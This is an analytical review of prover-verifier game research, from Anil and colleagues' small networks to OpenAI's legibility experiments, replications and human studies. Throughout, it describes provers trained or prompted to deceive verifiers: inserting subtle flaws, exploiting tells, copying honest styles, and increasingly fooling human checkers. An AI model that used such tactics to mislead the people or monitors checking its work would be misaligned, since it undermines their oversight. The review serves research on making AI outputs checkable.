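Anil and colleagues advise against judging the verifier by its accuracy during training, because it may be relying on a tell, a surface feature of the prover's messages that correlates with the right label without being evidence for it. For example, a prover network might produce slightly larger numbers when it is arguing for something false. A verifier that trains alongside it can learn this pattern and be right nearly every time without checking anything. If the prover's training then removes the pattern, the verifier can learn another tell because it is still training. Freezing the verifier stops it from learning new tells while further training can remove the prover's old ones.

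Researchers knew the problem from selective rationalisation, where one network picks a few words out of a text and another must classify the text from those words alone. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example: the selector picks a comma for one class and a full stop for the other, and the classifier is always right. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reports what looks like a real case, from an experiment on beer reviews. Most of the reviews of a beer's appearance open with its colour, and the selector seems to have used some colour words to signal a good review and others a bad one. Accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a model that read the whole review. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) still treats such collusion as a current problem, and cites an argument that some of the proposed fixes aren't guaranteed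 to prevent it.

The two networks in these examples cooperate. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adds an adversary. Suppose pictures of boats and pictures of islands both contain sea and sky. A helpful prover can show the verifier a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and the verifier learns to answer "boat" for sea and "island" for sky. An adversary then shows it the sky from a boat picture, and the verifier answers "island". After enough of these errors, the verifier stops giving a definite answer when shown sea or sky, and the helpful prover has to show it boats instead. In the game of Anil and colleagues, a single prover plays both roles, helping the verifier when a claim is true and deceiving it when the claim is false.

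### The channel and FindThePlus

On the channel task, the prover could choose from 16 tokens. Both networks were tiny, with hidden layers of 100 units, and the verifier was updated five times for each prover update. The verifier learned early that token 0 meant "no", and it had learned the whole protocol after about 400 iterations.

In FindThePlus, each image is a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue pixels containing a 3 by 3 plus sign, and the prover argues that the plus is blue. The verifier sees only part of the image. It converts the prover's message, a list of 32 numbers, into positions for four small viewing windows, and a final linear layer classifies what they show. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected the claim.

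For comparison, Anil and colleagues trained other verifiers alongside cooperative provers, which always argued for the right answer. The researchers then froze all the verifiers and attacked them.

| Task | Attack on the frozen verifier | Precision after the game | Precision after cooperative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel | Further-trained prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Erasure channel | Directly optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.0 |
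| FindThePlus | Further-trained prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | Directly optimised messages | 0.99 | 0.0 |

Recall was 1.0 in every case, so the zeros can't be precision, although the paper's column headings call them that. With equal numbers of true and false claims, a verifier that accepts everything has a precision of 0.5. The captions use the term "specificity", which is the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. Zero makes sense as a specificity, and it means that the cooperative verifiers could be persuaded to accept every false claim. Under either measure, the 0.99 means that the verifier accepted about one false claim in a hundred.

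The columns differ as much as possible because a prover and verifier trained to cooperate can succeed without evidence. For example, they can settle on token 5 to mean "yes" on the channel, and a hostile prover can then send token 5 for a false claim. The comparison shows that a verifier's training needs to include some attempts to deceive it, but it doesn't distinguish the prover–verifier game from other ways of providing them.

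### How much weight the results can bear

The perfect scores on the channel task are partly due to its design, because Anil and colleagues continued training until the verifier had learned a complete and sound protocol. A finished run therefore scores 1.0 by construction. The experiment shows that training can reach that point, though it took some tuning, and they found the Adam optimiser, larger batches and wider networks crucial. As in the three-token game, soundness also depends on the rule that no prover can send token 1 on a false claim.

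FindThePlus is the better test because the prover can point anywhere. But its figures come from the best checkpoint of each run and the best of four random seeds, where "best" meant most successful against optimised messages, which is one of the results the table reports. Choosing a checkpoint by attacking it is sensible, but the final score should come from a fresh attack or fresh runs, or it will overstate how well the method works. The selection mattered because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. A pair of networks that had settled into an equilibrium would not fluctuate this way, and Anil and colleagues themselves warn against deploying such a system before it reaches one.

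The training procedure also departed from Theorem 4. In FindThePlus the verifier got one update per prover update, rather than five, and whenever its accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 steps the prover got more, up to 15. With these extra updates the prover learned faster than the verifier, which is closer to the arrangement for a leading verifier, but without the leader's extra gradient term. The prover also trained for 100 steps to classify the images itself before the game began, so that its first messages would be informative. This directly addresses the coordination problem, but the experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the prover starts out uninformative. Training the prover to convergence before the game made the results worse.

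A successful attack shows that the verifier is unsound, but after a failed one, a bad proof may still exist that the optimiser didn't find, as Anil and colleagues acknowledge. L-BFGS starts from the prover's message and moves to a nearby optimum, so it can easily miss a better one elsewhere. FindThePlus would have allowed a much more thorough search. The message affects the verdict only through the positions of the four windows, and because the last layer is linear, each window contributes separately. An attacker could try a fine grid of positions for one window at a time and come close to establishing whether a bad proof exists for each image, which isn't possible when the message is a page of text.

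Later work on small networks has better statistics but the same gap. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, trained a verifier to classify images from a handful of concepts chosen by a helpful or a hostile prover. Over 10 or 20 seeds per dataset, average soundness ran from 97.9% to 100%, counting "don't know" as a sound answer. A theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues shows how far such a figure depends on the hostile prover. Let $\epsilon_s$ be the rate at which it fools the verifier, and let $\alpha$ be its strength, meaning how often it finds misleading evidence where such evidence exists, relative to the helpful prover's success at finding convincing evidence for the right answer. In the most favourable case, with balanced classes and no completeness error, the theorem guarantees that the helpful prover's evidence points to the right class with probability at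 least

$$\frac{1}{1+\epsilon_s/\alpha}$$

If an adversary as capable as the helpful prover ($\alpha = 1$) fools the verifier 1% of the time, the guarantee is 99%. At the same 1% rate, the guarantee drops to 91% with $\alpha = 0.1$ and to 50% with $\alpha = 0.01$. Turan and colleagues did not estimate $\alpha$. They gave both provers the same architecture and took that as a sign that $\alpha$ was close to 1.

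Both 2021 tasks also have an answer that one short message can prove. Hammond and Adam-Day tried the same one-message protocol on a task that required deciding whether two small graphs were the same apart from labelling. Over ten seeds, the verifier gained nothing from the prover, but it learned to solve the task when it could ask questions.

Researchers now run versions of the frozen-verifier test on language models, often with a much weaker attack. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answers to difficult science questions and instructions to argue for a wrong answer to each. An unchanged Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the verifier and accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers. It accepted 18 of 198 when the prover also knew that the verifier was a smaller model and had instructions to keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could easily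 be chance. Nobody trained the prover against this verifier, so these rates of 6% to 9% reflect instructions alone, and an optimised prover could do considerably better.

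## Training language models to give checkable solutions to school mathematics

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, by Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, was the first large test of the game with language models. The provers solved school word problems by writing paragraphs of reasoning, whereas the small networks of 2021 had sent each other tokens and coordinates. Much smaller verifiers scored the solutions. These verifiers were partly a stand-in for people, who may one day have to check the work of models more capable than they are.

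The prover in this game chooses the answer as well as the argument, whereas in the 2021 game the claim came with the input and the prover only had to argue for it. The same prover writes correct solutions when prompted to be helpful and incorrect ones when prompted to be sneaky. In both roles, it is trained to get a high score from the verifier.

### A theorem about final answers

Let $x$ be a problem and $z$ a solution, and let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if the final answer in $z$ matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The reasoning before the final answer does not affect $c$. The verifier gives each solution a score $v$ between 0 and 1, and its loss is zero only if $v = c$ for every solution from the helpful and sneaky provers.

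The prover's reward $r(v,q)$ depends on the score and on whether the solution suits its role. If it does, $q$ is 1, and otherwise $q$ is 0. Kirchner and colleagues require two things of this reward:

$$r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0)\;\text{ for all } v_1, v_2 \qquad\qquad r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1)\;\text{ whenever } v_1 > v_2$$

Under the left-hand condition, a solution that suits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, whatever scores the verifier gives them. Under the right-hand condition, among solutions that suit the role, those the verifier scores higher earn more.

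Their Theorem 1 states that in the verifier-leading version of this game, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. Completeness here also requires the helpful prover to get every problem right. The main step of the proof shows that if the verifier's loss is zero at equilibrium, no wrong solution to any problem can score above zero. Suppose one did. The sneaky prover must be sending something else for that problem. If it is sending a different wrong solution, that one scores zero, so the prover would gain by switching. If it is sending a correct solution, it would also gain by switching, because any wrong solution suits its role better. In both cases the sneaky prover is not playing a best response, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

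This version avoids the ties that infinite log losses caused in the 2021 theorem. With finite rewards, every successful deception raises the sneaky prover's average reward. Every best response to a complete and sound verifier also leaves that verifier with zero loss, so the result doesn't depend on how the prover breaks ties.

The proof assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss. This is true if the verifier can be any function, because correctness depends only on the problem and the final answer. The verifier could solve the problem itself, compare its answer with the prover's and ignore the rest of the solution. Such a verifier is complete and sound, so it satisfies the theorem, but it would give a helpful prover the highest reward for gibberish that ends in the right answer. The theorem therefore doesn't imply legibility, which is how easily a person or a weaker model can judge whether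 a solution is correct.

The game is more useful when the verifier is too weak to solve the problems itself. Such a verifier could still reach zero loss by accepting only solutions whose steps are small enough for it to check and rejecting all others, including correct ones it can't follow. Its loss counts only the solutions the provers send, so this strictness doesn't increase its loss once the helpful prover writes in small steps. This again relies on the realisability assumption, here that a network of a given size can implement such a rule. The assumption is safest for an all-powerful verifier, but the game is unnecessary in that case.

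The theorem also allows the prover to be any deterministic function from problems to solutions. Such a prover can change its solution to one problem without changing the others, and the proof relies on this. A language model uses the same weights for every problem and chooses its words partly at random. Even when no change to its weights would improve it overall, there may be an incorrect solution that the verifier would accept but the model doesn't produce. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't match these assumptions and that neural networks aren't guaranteed to find the equilibrium efficiently.

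Under the paper's definitions, the order of play matters less than in the 2021 game, though the paper doesn't mention this. Suppose all the players choose at once and the verifier can be any function. The reward uses the answer key to make the helpful prover send right answers and the sneaky prover wrong ones, whatever the verifier does, which removes the coordination problem. The verifier's best response is to score the right answers 1 and the wrong ones 0. The sneaky prover is then playing a best response only if no wrong answer would score above 0, so every Nash equilibrium is also complete and sound.

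The problem comes back when the verifier is weak. If both provers write solutions that the verifier can't follow, its best response is to give every solution a 50% chance of being correct, and then neither prover gains by writing more clearly. Training has to avoid this outcome, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to do so.

### A round of training

The problems came from GSM, a standard collection of grade-school word problems with known answers, and from 100,000 more that ChatGPT generated. The verifier trained on half of the problems and the prover on the other half. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had been lightly trained on worked mathematics. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the prover's pretraining used roughly a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's.

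Each round starts with the verifier. It learns from solutions by the original prover and by the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each. Given a correct solution $z^+$ and an incorrect one $z^-$ to the same problem, it learns to score the correct one higher. Apart from notation, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_V = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(V(x,z^+) - V(x,z^-)\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,V(x,z)^2$$

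where $V$ is the score, which can now be any number, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The loss on comparisons depends only on gaps, so the $\lambda$ term is there to keep the scores centred on zero.

A verifier trained this way ranks solutions to the same problem. It has no built-in threshold for accepting a solution, although soundness concerns which solutions a verifier accepts. Kirchner and colleagues chose the comparison loss for engineering convenience. In their early experiments, a loss on individual solutions led to much the same behaviour.

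The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover against it by reinforcement learning. The prompt randomly assigns the prover a helpful or sneaky role. The sneaky prompt sets a "dishonest mode" and instructs the prover to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and not to point the flaw out. In the main runs, this phase ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's data, reset both models to their starting weights, and begin the next round, which differs only in its data mixture.

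The verifier's weights are fixed before the prover trains, but the verifier isn't a leader in the theorem's sense, because it is trained to minimise its error only on solutions that already exist. It is closer to one player in fictitious play, an old method for solving simultaneous games by having players respond to the record of their opponents' past moves. Kirchner and colleagues describe their schemes as adaptations of single-turn simultaneous games.

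Training takes several rounds because the verifier is not a true leader, which would rule out exploits before the prover tried them. OpenAI explains that the sneaky prover easily fools the verifier at first, but its wrong solutions go into the next verifier's training data, and the same trick then stops working. Any soundness has to come from accumulating exploits this way until the prover can't find new ones. This may work well if the exploits fall into a few broad types, but badly if there are always more to find.

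In the main runs, the sneaky prover needed more training steps with each round to make its wrong solutions convincing. The helpful prover solved more problems as a round went on, then fewer towards the end, possibly because it shares its weights with the sneaky prover.

The wrong solutions also changed, with their errors becoming more isolated over the rounds. One high-scoring example from early in the second round answers a question about lemonade sales by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculating about the seller's relatives. Two rounds later, the sneaky prover was given a problem about two flatmates with 1,150 square feet to paint, where a gallon covers 400. Its solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it calls for four gallons when three would be enough, but every other step is correct. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions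 of the wrong solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest-rated portion of each solution stayed very poor, so GPT-4 could still find the errors.

### Three rewards for the prover

The theorem leaves the exact reward open, and Kirchner and colleagues tried three.

*Signed relative convincingness* uses a solution's relative score, which is its score minus the average for the batch of solutions that the prover wrote to the same problem in the same role. A solution at or below the average earns −1. A solution above the average earns its relative score if it suits the role, and the negative of that score if it doesn't.

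*Correctness-gated convincingness* gives the verifier's score to solutions that suit the role and a fixed penalty, −2 in the experiments, to all others.

*Convincingness alone* gives every solution the verifier's score. The prover has no role, and nothing in its reward depends on the answer key.

The table applies these rules to an invented batch of four solutions by a helpful prover, with scores that average zero.

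| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed relative | Correctness-gated | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

The gated reward satisfies both of the theorem's conditions, as long as the penalty is below any score the verifier gives. The signed reward violates the condition that suiting the role comes first, because the mildly convincing wrong solution gets −0.5 while the unconvincing correct one gets −1. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put being convincing ahead of suiting the role, and found that this helped training converge.

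The signed reward gave the best results, although it does not fit the theorem and the gated reward does. Under the gated reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5. A verifier that was becoming sounder should have taken more steps to fool each round.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the gated reward, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the signed reward, at one verifier size, and reused that mixture for the gated one. They say that better tuning or more rounds might have changed the result. Even so, the theorem describes equilibria and doesn't describe how training reaches them, so a reward chosen to satisfy it may still be a poor choice for training.

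### When the verifier learns a style

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the gated reward failed because the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles. From the second round on, most of the correct solutions in the verifier's data come from the helpful prover and most of the wrong ones from the sneaky prover. If the helpful prover tends to write in short numbered steps and the sneaky prover in long paragraphs, for example, a verifier can score nearly everything correctly from the layout, and learning to do so is much easier than learning arithmetic.

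In the next phase, the sneaky prover only has to copy the helpful prover's layout, and the next verifier learns little from the resulting solutions about spotting a wrong step. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect solutions, but this prevents the problem only if the balance also holds within each prover's solutions. A sneaky prover that is wrong 95% of the time supplies few correct solutions to balance against its incorrect ones.

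To measure the separation, Kirchner and colleagues saved the prover every 400 training steps and trained a very small network to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They scored this network by the probability that it ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Under the signed reward, this probability was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. Under the gated reward, the two kinds of solution remained highly separable throughout training.

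The rewards may explain this. Under the gated reward, any wrong answer earns a sneaky prover more than any right one, so at first it gains most by making its answers wrong. Its accuracy fell quickly, while its scores rose more slowly. Under the signed reward, an unconvincing solution earns −1 whether or not its correctness matches the prover's role, so both provers have to move towards solutions that the verifier currently scores highly, and they will probably end up writing alike. The sneaky prover's wrong solutions then have the same format as the helpful prover's solutions, and a verifier can tell them apart only by checking the mathematics.

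This explanation fits the data, but the two rewards in the experiment differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. The explanation would be more convincing if rewriting all the solutions into a common format made the gated reward work. *Prover-Verifier Games for AI Control*, a 2026 workshop paper on monitoring AI agents, reports the same weakness in simultaneous play.

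### Attacks by separately trained provers

The rise in the number of steps the sneaky prover needed per round is weak evidence of soundness, because the sneaky prover shared its weights with the helpful one, which may have held it back. Kirchner and colleagues therefore froze verifiers from five rounds of signed-reward training and trained new, sneaky-only provers against them, running one attack with each of the three rewards.

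An attack using the signed or gated reward counted as successful if 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and these wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. The attack that rewarded only convincingness counted as successful if training for a higher score reduced the attacker's accuracy to below 20%.

Later verifiers took longer to exploit, and so did larger ones. With a verifier one hundredth the size of the prover, measured by pretraining computation, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after round 0. With a verifier one thousandth the size, the attackers with the signed reward and with convincingness alone kept finding exploits until round 4. (The paper's list of experimental settings gives 4,000 steps for what appears to be the same test, so the exact budget is uncertain.)

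These results are the best evidence that the training made the verifiers sounder, because two of the attacks used rewards absent from the verifiers' training. Verifiers that had only memorised the tricks of their own sneaky provers should have done worse against those attacks. The verifiers also improved without anyone specifying in advance what a convincing wrong solution looks like.

The verifiers' soundness is harder to judge. Success with the signed and gated rewards depends on an average over problems, whereas a sound verifier accepts no wrong solution to any problem. An attacker that fooled the verifier completely on one problem in ten and failed on the rest would probably count as unsuccessful. The attackers were also the same kind of model as the helpful prover and had a limited number of steps. Kirchner and colleagues say that the attacks are far from complete, and that a fuller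 test would include methods that use the verifier's own weights to search for exploits. A larger verifier may also resist attack largely because it can work out more of the answers itself, rather than because it checks the solutions. Showing it only the final answers would help show how much of its performance comes from solving the problems itself.

They also tested selection, a milder attack in which someone samples many solutions and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. They drew up to 2,560 solutions per problem from the helpful prover of a given round, assembled batches in which exactly half were correct, and checked how often the top-scoring solution was correct. This rate rose over the rounds. The even split kept later verifiers from looking better merely because their provers solved more problems. But the wrong solutions were ordinary mistakes by a prover trained to be correct,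 so the test shows that verifiers got better at ranking honest attempts, not whether they got better at ranking solutions written to deceive them.

### Training on convincingness alone

The third reward is the closest to ordinary practice with reward models, where nobody deliberately trains the policy to be wrong. Kirchner and colleagues turned training with this reward into a repeated game, which they call iterative goodharting after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it.

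In each round, the researchers train the prover on the verifier's score until the prover's accuracy falls below 20%. By then, the prover has found wrong answers that the verifier scores higher than right ones. The researchers then collect solutions from every stage of that decline, half correct and half incorrect, and mix them into the next verifier's training data. They use the answer key to label the verifier's training data but not to compute the prover's reward.

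The method partly worked. For verifiers ranging from 1/10,000 of the prover's size to the same size, the collapse in accuracy generally came later with each round, though at 1/1,000 it sometimes came earlier again. Verifiers between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's size benefited most. Up to 1/100, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer over-optimise within 8,000 steps. However, the verifiers' resistance to attacks by sneaky provers increased in some rounds and not in others.

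Some of that gap follows from the reward. Suppose a verifier scores correct solutions at 1 and one kind of incorrect solution at 0.9. A prover rewarded for convincingness alone has no reason to write the incorrect solution if it can write a correct one, so that kind of error never appears in the verifier's training data. A sneaky prover can't use correct solutions, so it writes the incorrect one. Training on convincingness alone finds incorrect solutions that score higher than correct ones, but a sound verifier must also reject incorrect solutions that score lower.

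Like the sneaky prover, a policy that can't find the right answer can score well only by convincing the judge of a wrong one. On hard problems, it will produce the bad solution that the judge scores at 0.9. A judge that was reliable against policies on easy tasks may therefore fail on harder ones, even if no policy has become more deceptive.

### Verifiers that were too small or too large

The verifier's size mattered a good deal. Training with the signed reward went similarly for verifiers between one thousandth and about one sixtieth of the prover's size. Kirchner and colleagues report two failures outside that range.

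At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the provers were weak. One sample solution to a problem about a father's age opens with repeated sentences about introducing useful concepts and notations, then counts the ages in dollars and concludes that someone paid 385 dollars. The verifier had rewarded this text, presumably because it had learned to recognize phrases common in correct solutions and little else, so the helpful prover couldn't learn from it to write checkable solutions.

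At the other extreme, a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Its provers solved many problems but wrote solutions that were hard to follow. This is surprising at first, since a larger verifier should be closer to the theorem's perfect classifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. Both models came from the same family, so a prover of equal size may well share the verifier's weaknesses. They add that poor tuning could explain the failures at both extremes. Testing an equally large verifier from another family would help show whether size or resemblance causes the problem.

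Evidence from outside this experiment supports the lower limit. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has language models question one another's answers without further training, and compares the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts with that of those it rejects. The difference was clear on chemistry and physics questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science set, but collapsed on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection. The paper attributes this collapse to the verifier's lack of knowledge. A verifier at the limit of its competence raises false objections and misses real errors, which reduces both completeness and soundness.

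The lower limit is more worrying for anyone hoping to use small verifiers on very capable provers. If the prover improves while the verifier stays the same, the ratio between them shrinks towards the range in which training broke down. School mathematics may also be a favourable setting, because a small model can check one multiplication at a time, and Kirchner and colleagues describe their dataset as relatively easy, with fairly standardised solutions. Nobody knows whether the workable range of sizes would be wider or narrower on problems where each step is hard to check.

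### Later versions of the game

OpenAI didn't disclose the exact sizes of the models used in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility*, which makes independent attempts valuable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee repeated the training with open models, a Llama 2 prover with 7 billion parameters and a Qwen2 verifier with 1.5 billion. The helpful prover's accuracy declined late in a round, as it had in the original. Kim and Lee stopped in the fourth round because the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful one's scores during eight passes through the data.

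That agrees with the original pattern, but it is only a partial replication. Kim and Lee gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, rescaled the verifier's scores and used a different training algorithm and verifier loss. They also observed the sneaky prover's failure only in the training run, without the separate attackers that made the original result more credible. The helpful prover solved far fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone.

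Other researchers have moved the game from whole solutions to single steps, which addresses one defect of the theorem, that it covers only the final answer. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a "sneaky generator" to turn a correct step of a solution into a wrong one, and a critic to find the error. Both start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The winner of each encounter receives a reward of +1 and the loser −1.

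Answer keys don't show whether individual steps are correct, so the method labels a step by how often solutions continued from it reach the right final answer. Another language model completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The pair enters the game only if the model reaches the right answer in at least 75% of attempts from the original step and in none from the altered one. This strict filter still depends on known final answers. It also excludes errors that a good solver would notice and correct, though a critic should catch those too.

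The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a human-annotated collection of reasoning errors, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. This is evidence that the critic learned something general about errors from the game. But because the figure is an average over a fixed benchmark, it is only weak evidence of how well the critic would do against a prover trained to fool it.

Chen and colleagues also found that the opponents should be evenly matched. Their first sneaky generator was weaker than their first critic, and the gap widened after one round of training. They therefore had the newer generator play against the older critic to produce the next round's data, and the critic trained on those games continued to improve. In both this game and the one with provers and verifiers of different sizes, training seems to need an adversary that wins only some of the time.

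Training an adversary takes a lot of compute. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) divides a task between a model that searches for evidence and a model that generates the answer, and adds noise to the evidence instead of training a sneaky searcher. The paper describes the result as a lightweight analogue of a prover–verifier game. Noise can make a model less easily misled on average, but it isn't targeted at the model's particular weaknesses, so the method mostly loses the connection to soundness.

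Writing the verifier by hand is another way to avoid the flaws of a learned one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points to Self-Proving Models, a method that uses a fixed, manually specified verifier to send the trained model queries about each of its answers. Soundness then holds against every prover, while the model's ability to convince the verifier holds only on average. The method works only for problems for which people can write such a verifier, and there are far fewer of these than problems for which people have answers.

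The least encouraging result comes from a related game, prover–estimator debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator assigns each a probability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game on questions about long passages of text, with rewards set to follow the theory. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into equilibria that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that gradient training may not reach an equilibrium with good incentives.

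Their models had about a billion parameters each and trained for at most 100 iterations, so the conclusion that scale alone does not explain the failure seems premature. Their prover also had to produce useful decompositions of an argument before the estimator could learn much from them. The OpenAI provers had an easier start because they could already solve many of the problems and had seen human-written derivations. Still, the experiment showed that language models can reach the uninformative outcome that the theory of simultaneous play allows, even with rewards meant to prevent it.

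## Whether solutions a small model can check are easier for people to judge

The small verifiers in OpenAI's experiments were partly a stand-in for people, so *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* also includes two tests with human readers. Kirchner and colleagues tested the helpful prover in a large randomised study and the sneaky prover in a small pilot, which they call potentially flawed.

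### Contractors with 45 seconds

In the main study, 75 contractors judged whether solutions to school word problems were correct. They had at most 45 seconds per solution and couldn't use scratch paper, calculators or the internet. The researchers told them to judge the whole solution, to be lenient about language and to guess if time ran out. They assigned solutions at random, balanced correct and incorrect ones for each person, and limited everyone to four hours to reduce learning and fatigue. They excluded four contractors whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from chance. The study produced 15,983 judgments, more than 200 per person.

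The time limit is important because most adults, given a few minutes and a pencil, could solve these problems themselves and ignore the model's solution. With only 45 seconds, they have to rely on what the model has written, which makes them weak verifiers in roughly the sense that a small model is.

Some of the solutions came from the starting model, which had been trained on human-written derivations. Others came from the same model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correctness of final answers. The rest came from the helpful prover at the end of each round of the game.

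Contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, but they were noticeably slower and less accurate with the model trained only for correctness. That model had learned to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even when the final answer was right. Contractors' accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

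With the helpful prover, contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, although it solved substantially more problems. Kirchner and colleagues show these changes in charts but don't state their size in the text. The word "improve" in their title is accurate in comparison with earlier rounds and with correctness-only training, which made solutions harder to judge, but not in comparison with the starting model.

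The measurement probably makes the correctness-only model look worse than it was. The automatic grader labeled solutions correct or incorrect by their final answer alone, whereas contractors had to judge the whole solution. A contractor who followed the instructions by rejecting an incomprehensible solution with the right final answer was apparently counted as wrong.

The choice of problems may have a similar effect. The researchers drew 128 solutions per problem and kept only problems with at least one correct and one incorrect solution, which excluded about a third of the problems in each round. A more accurate model solves more problems correctly every time, so its remaining problems are likely to be harder. This would bias the comparison against the correctness-only model, which was the most accurate. It also makes the helpful prover's result more credible, because contractors got better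 at judging its solutions even though its remaining problems had probably become harder.

The averages also pool correct and incorrect solutions. Contractors' accuracy could rise because they accepted more correct solutions, even if they missed just as many errors, and that would improve only completeness. *HoT* (2025), which found that highlighting the relevant facts in a model's answer helps people check it faster, reports people's accuracy separately for right and wrong answers. The same split here would show whether legibility training helped people notice mistakes. It would not show whether people notice deliberately misleading errors, because the helpful prover was trained to be correct.

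### The pilot with deceptive solutions

The evidence on deliberate deception comes from the pilot, in which 10 contractors had one minute per solution. They judged solutions from the sneaky prover and from the training runs that rewarded only convincingness. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions started comparatively high but fell over the rounds.

The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so the cause of the fall is unclear. Fatigue could have produced it without any change in the solutions, and practice could have hidden part of a larger fall. The paper's abstract reports the result without this caveat. Giving each person only one condition avoids the problem. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) does this with 129 students, each of whom checked ten explanations of school mathematics, some with injected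 errors, in one of four formats.

Kirchner and colleagues interpret the fall as an encouraging sign that people and small verifiers find the same errors hard to see, since the verifier is meant to stand in for people. But if the fall is real, it also means that the game trains a model to write wrong solutions that people increasingly miss. Each new verifier learns from the previous round's deceptions, while the contractors had no such training, so the verifier can become sounder even as people are fooled more often. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover's flawed solutions to train critique models, which point out errors in other models' work.

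The pilot also found no significant difference in people's accuracy across three rounds of training on convincingness alone. That training had made the verifiers more robust to over-optimisation, so the result is weak evidence that a better verifier doesn't automatically produce solutions people can judge. But this comparison has the same design flaw as the rest of the pilot.

### The legibility tax

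The helpful prover ended up less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, at 60% compared with 80% according to Kim and Lee. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

A likely reason for the legibility tax is that, in this experiment, the model used the same text to work out its answer and to explain it to the verifier and the contractors. A language model gets more problems right when it can write out its working. Solving a problem in three different ways, for example, helps it avoid mistakes but makes its solution tedious to check. Training for legibility discourages this kind of working, even where the model needs it.

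Kirchner and colleagues therefore think their estimate of the tax may be too pessimistic. They propose training one model to reach the right answer by whatever reasoning works, and a second to turn that reasoning into a justification people can follow. They also see leaving the first model's reasoning alone as safer, because optimising it for appearance might teach the model to hide its intentions.

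The size of the legibility tax also depends on when training stops. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only run earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, though they know of no principled way to choose when. The most informative comparison would be between the helpful prover and a correctness-only model stopped at the same accuracy. If people could judge both models' solutions equally well, the game would have had no advantage over stopping early.

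### Separating the solver from the translator

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee carry out the proposal to separate solving from explaining. They train a solver for correctness, then fix its weights. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's working, then rewrites the solution. Its faithful role is to keep the solver's final answer and make the solution convincing. Its sneaky role is to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it is shown the correct answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier learns to tell solutions with correct answers from those with incorrect ones.

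Write $s$ for the solver's solution to problem $x$, $\tau(s)$ for the faithful translation and $z$ for any solution at all. As before, $c$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Kim and Lee define completeness and soundness as

$$c(x,\tau(s)) = 1 \Rightarrow v(x,\tau(s)) = 1 \qquad\qquad \forall z:\; c(x,z)=0 \Rightarrow v(x,z)=0$$

Both conditions must hold for every problem. Completeness requires only that the verifier accept the translation whenever the solver was right. Unlike in the original game, the solver doesn't have to get every problem right, so a mediocre solver can still be part of a complete and sound protocol.

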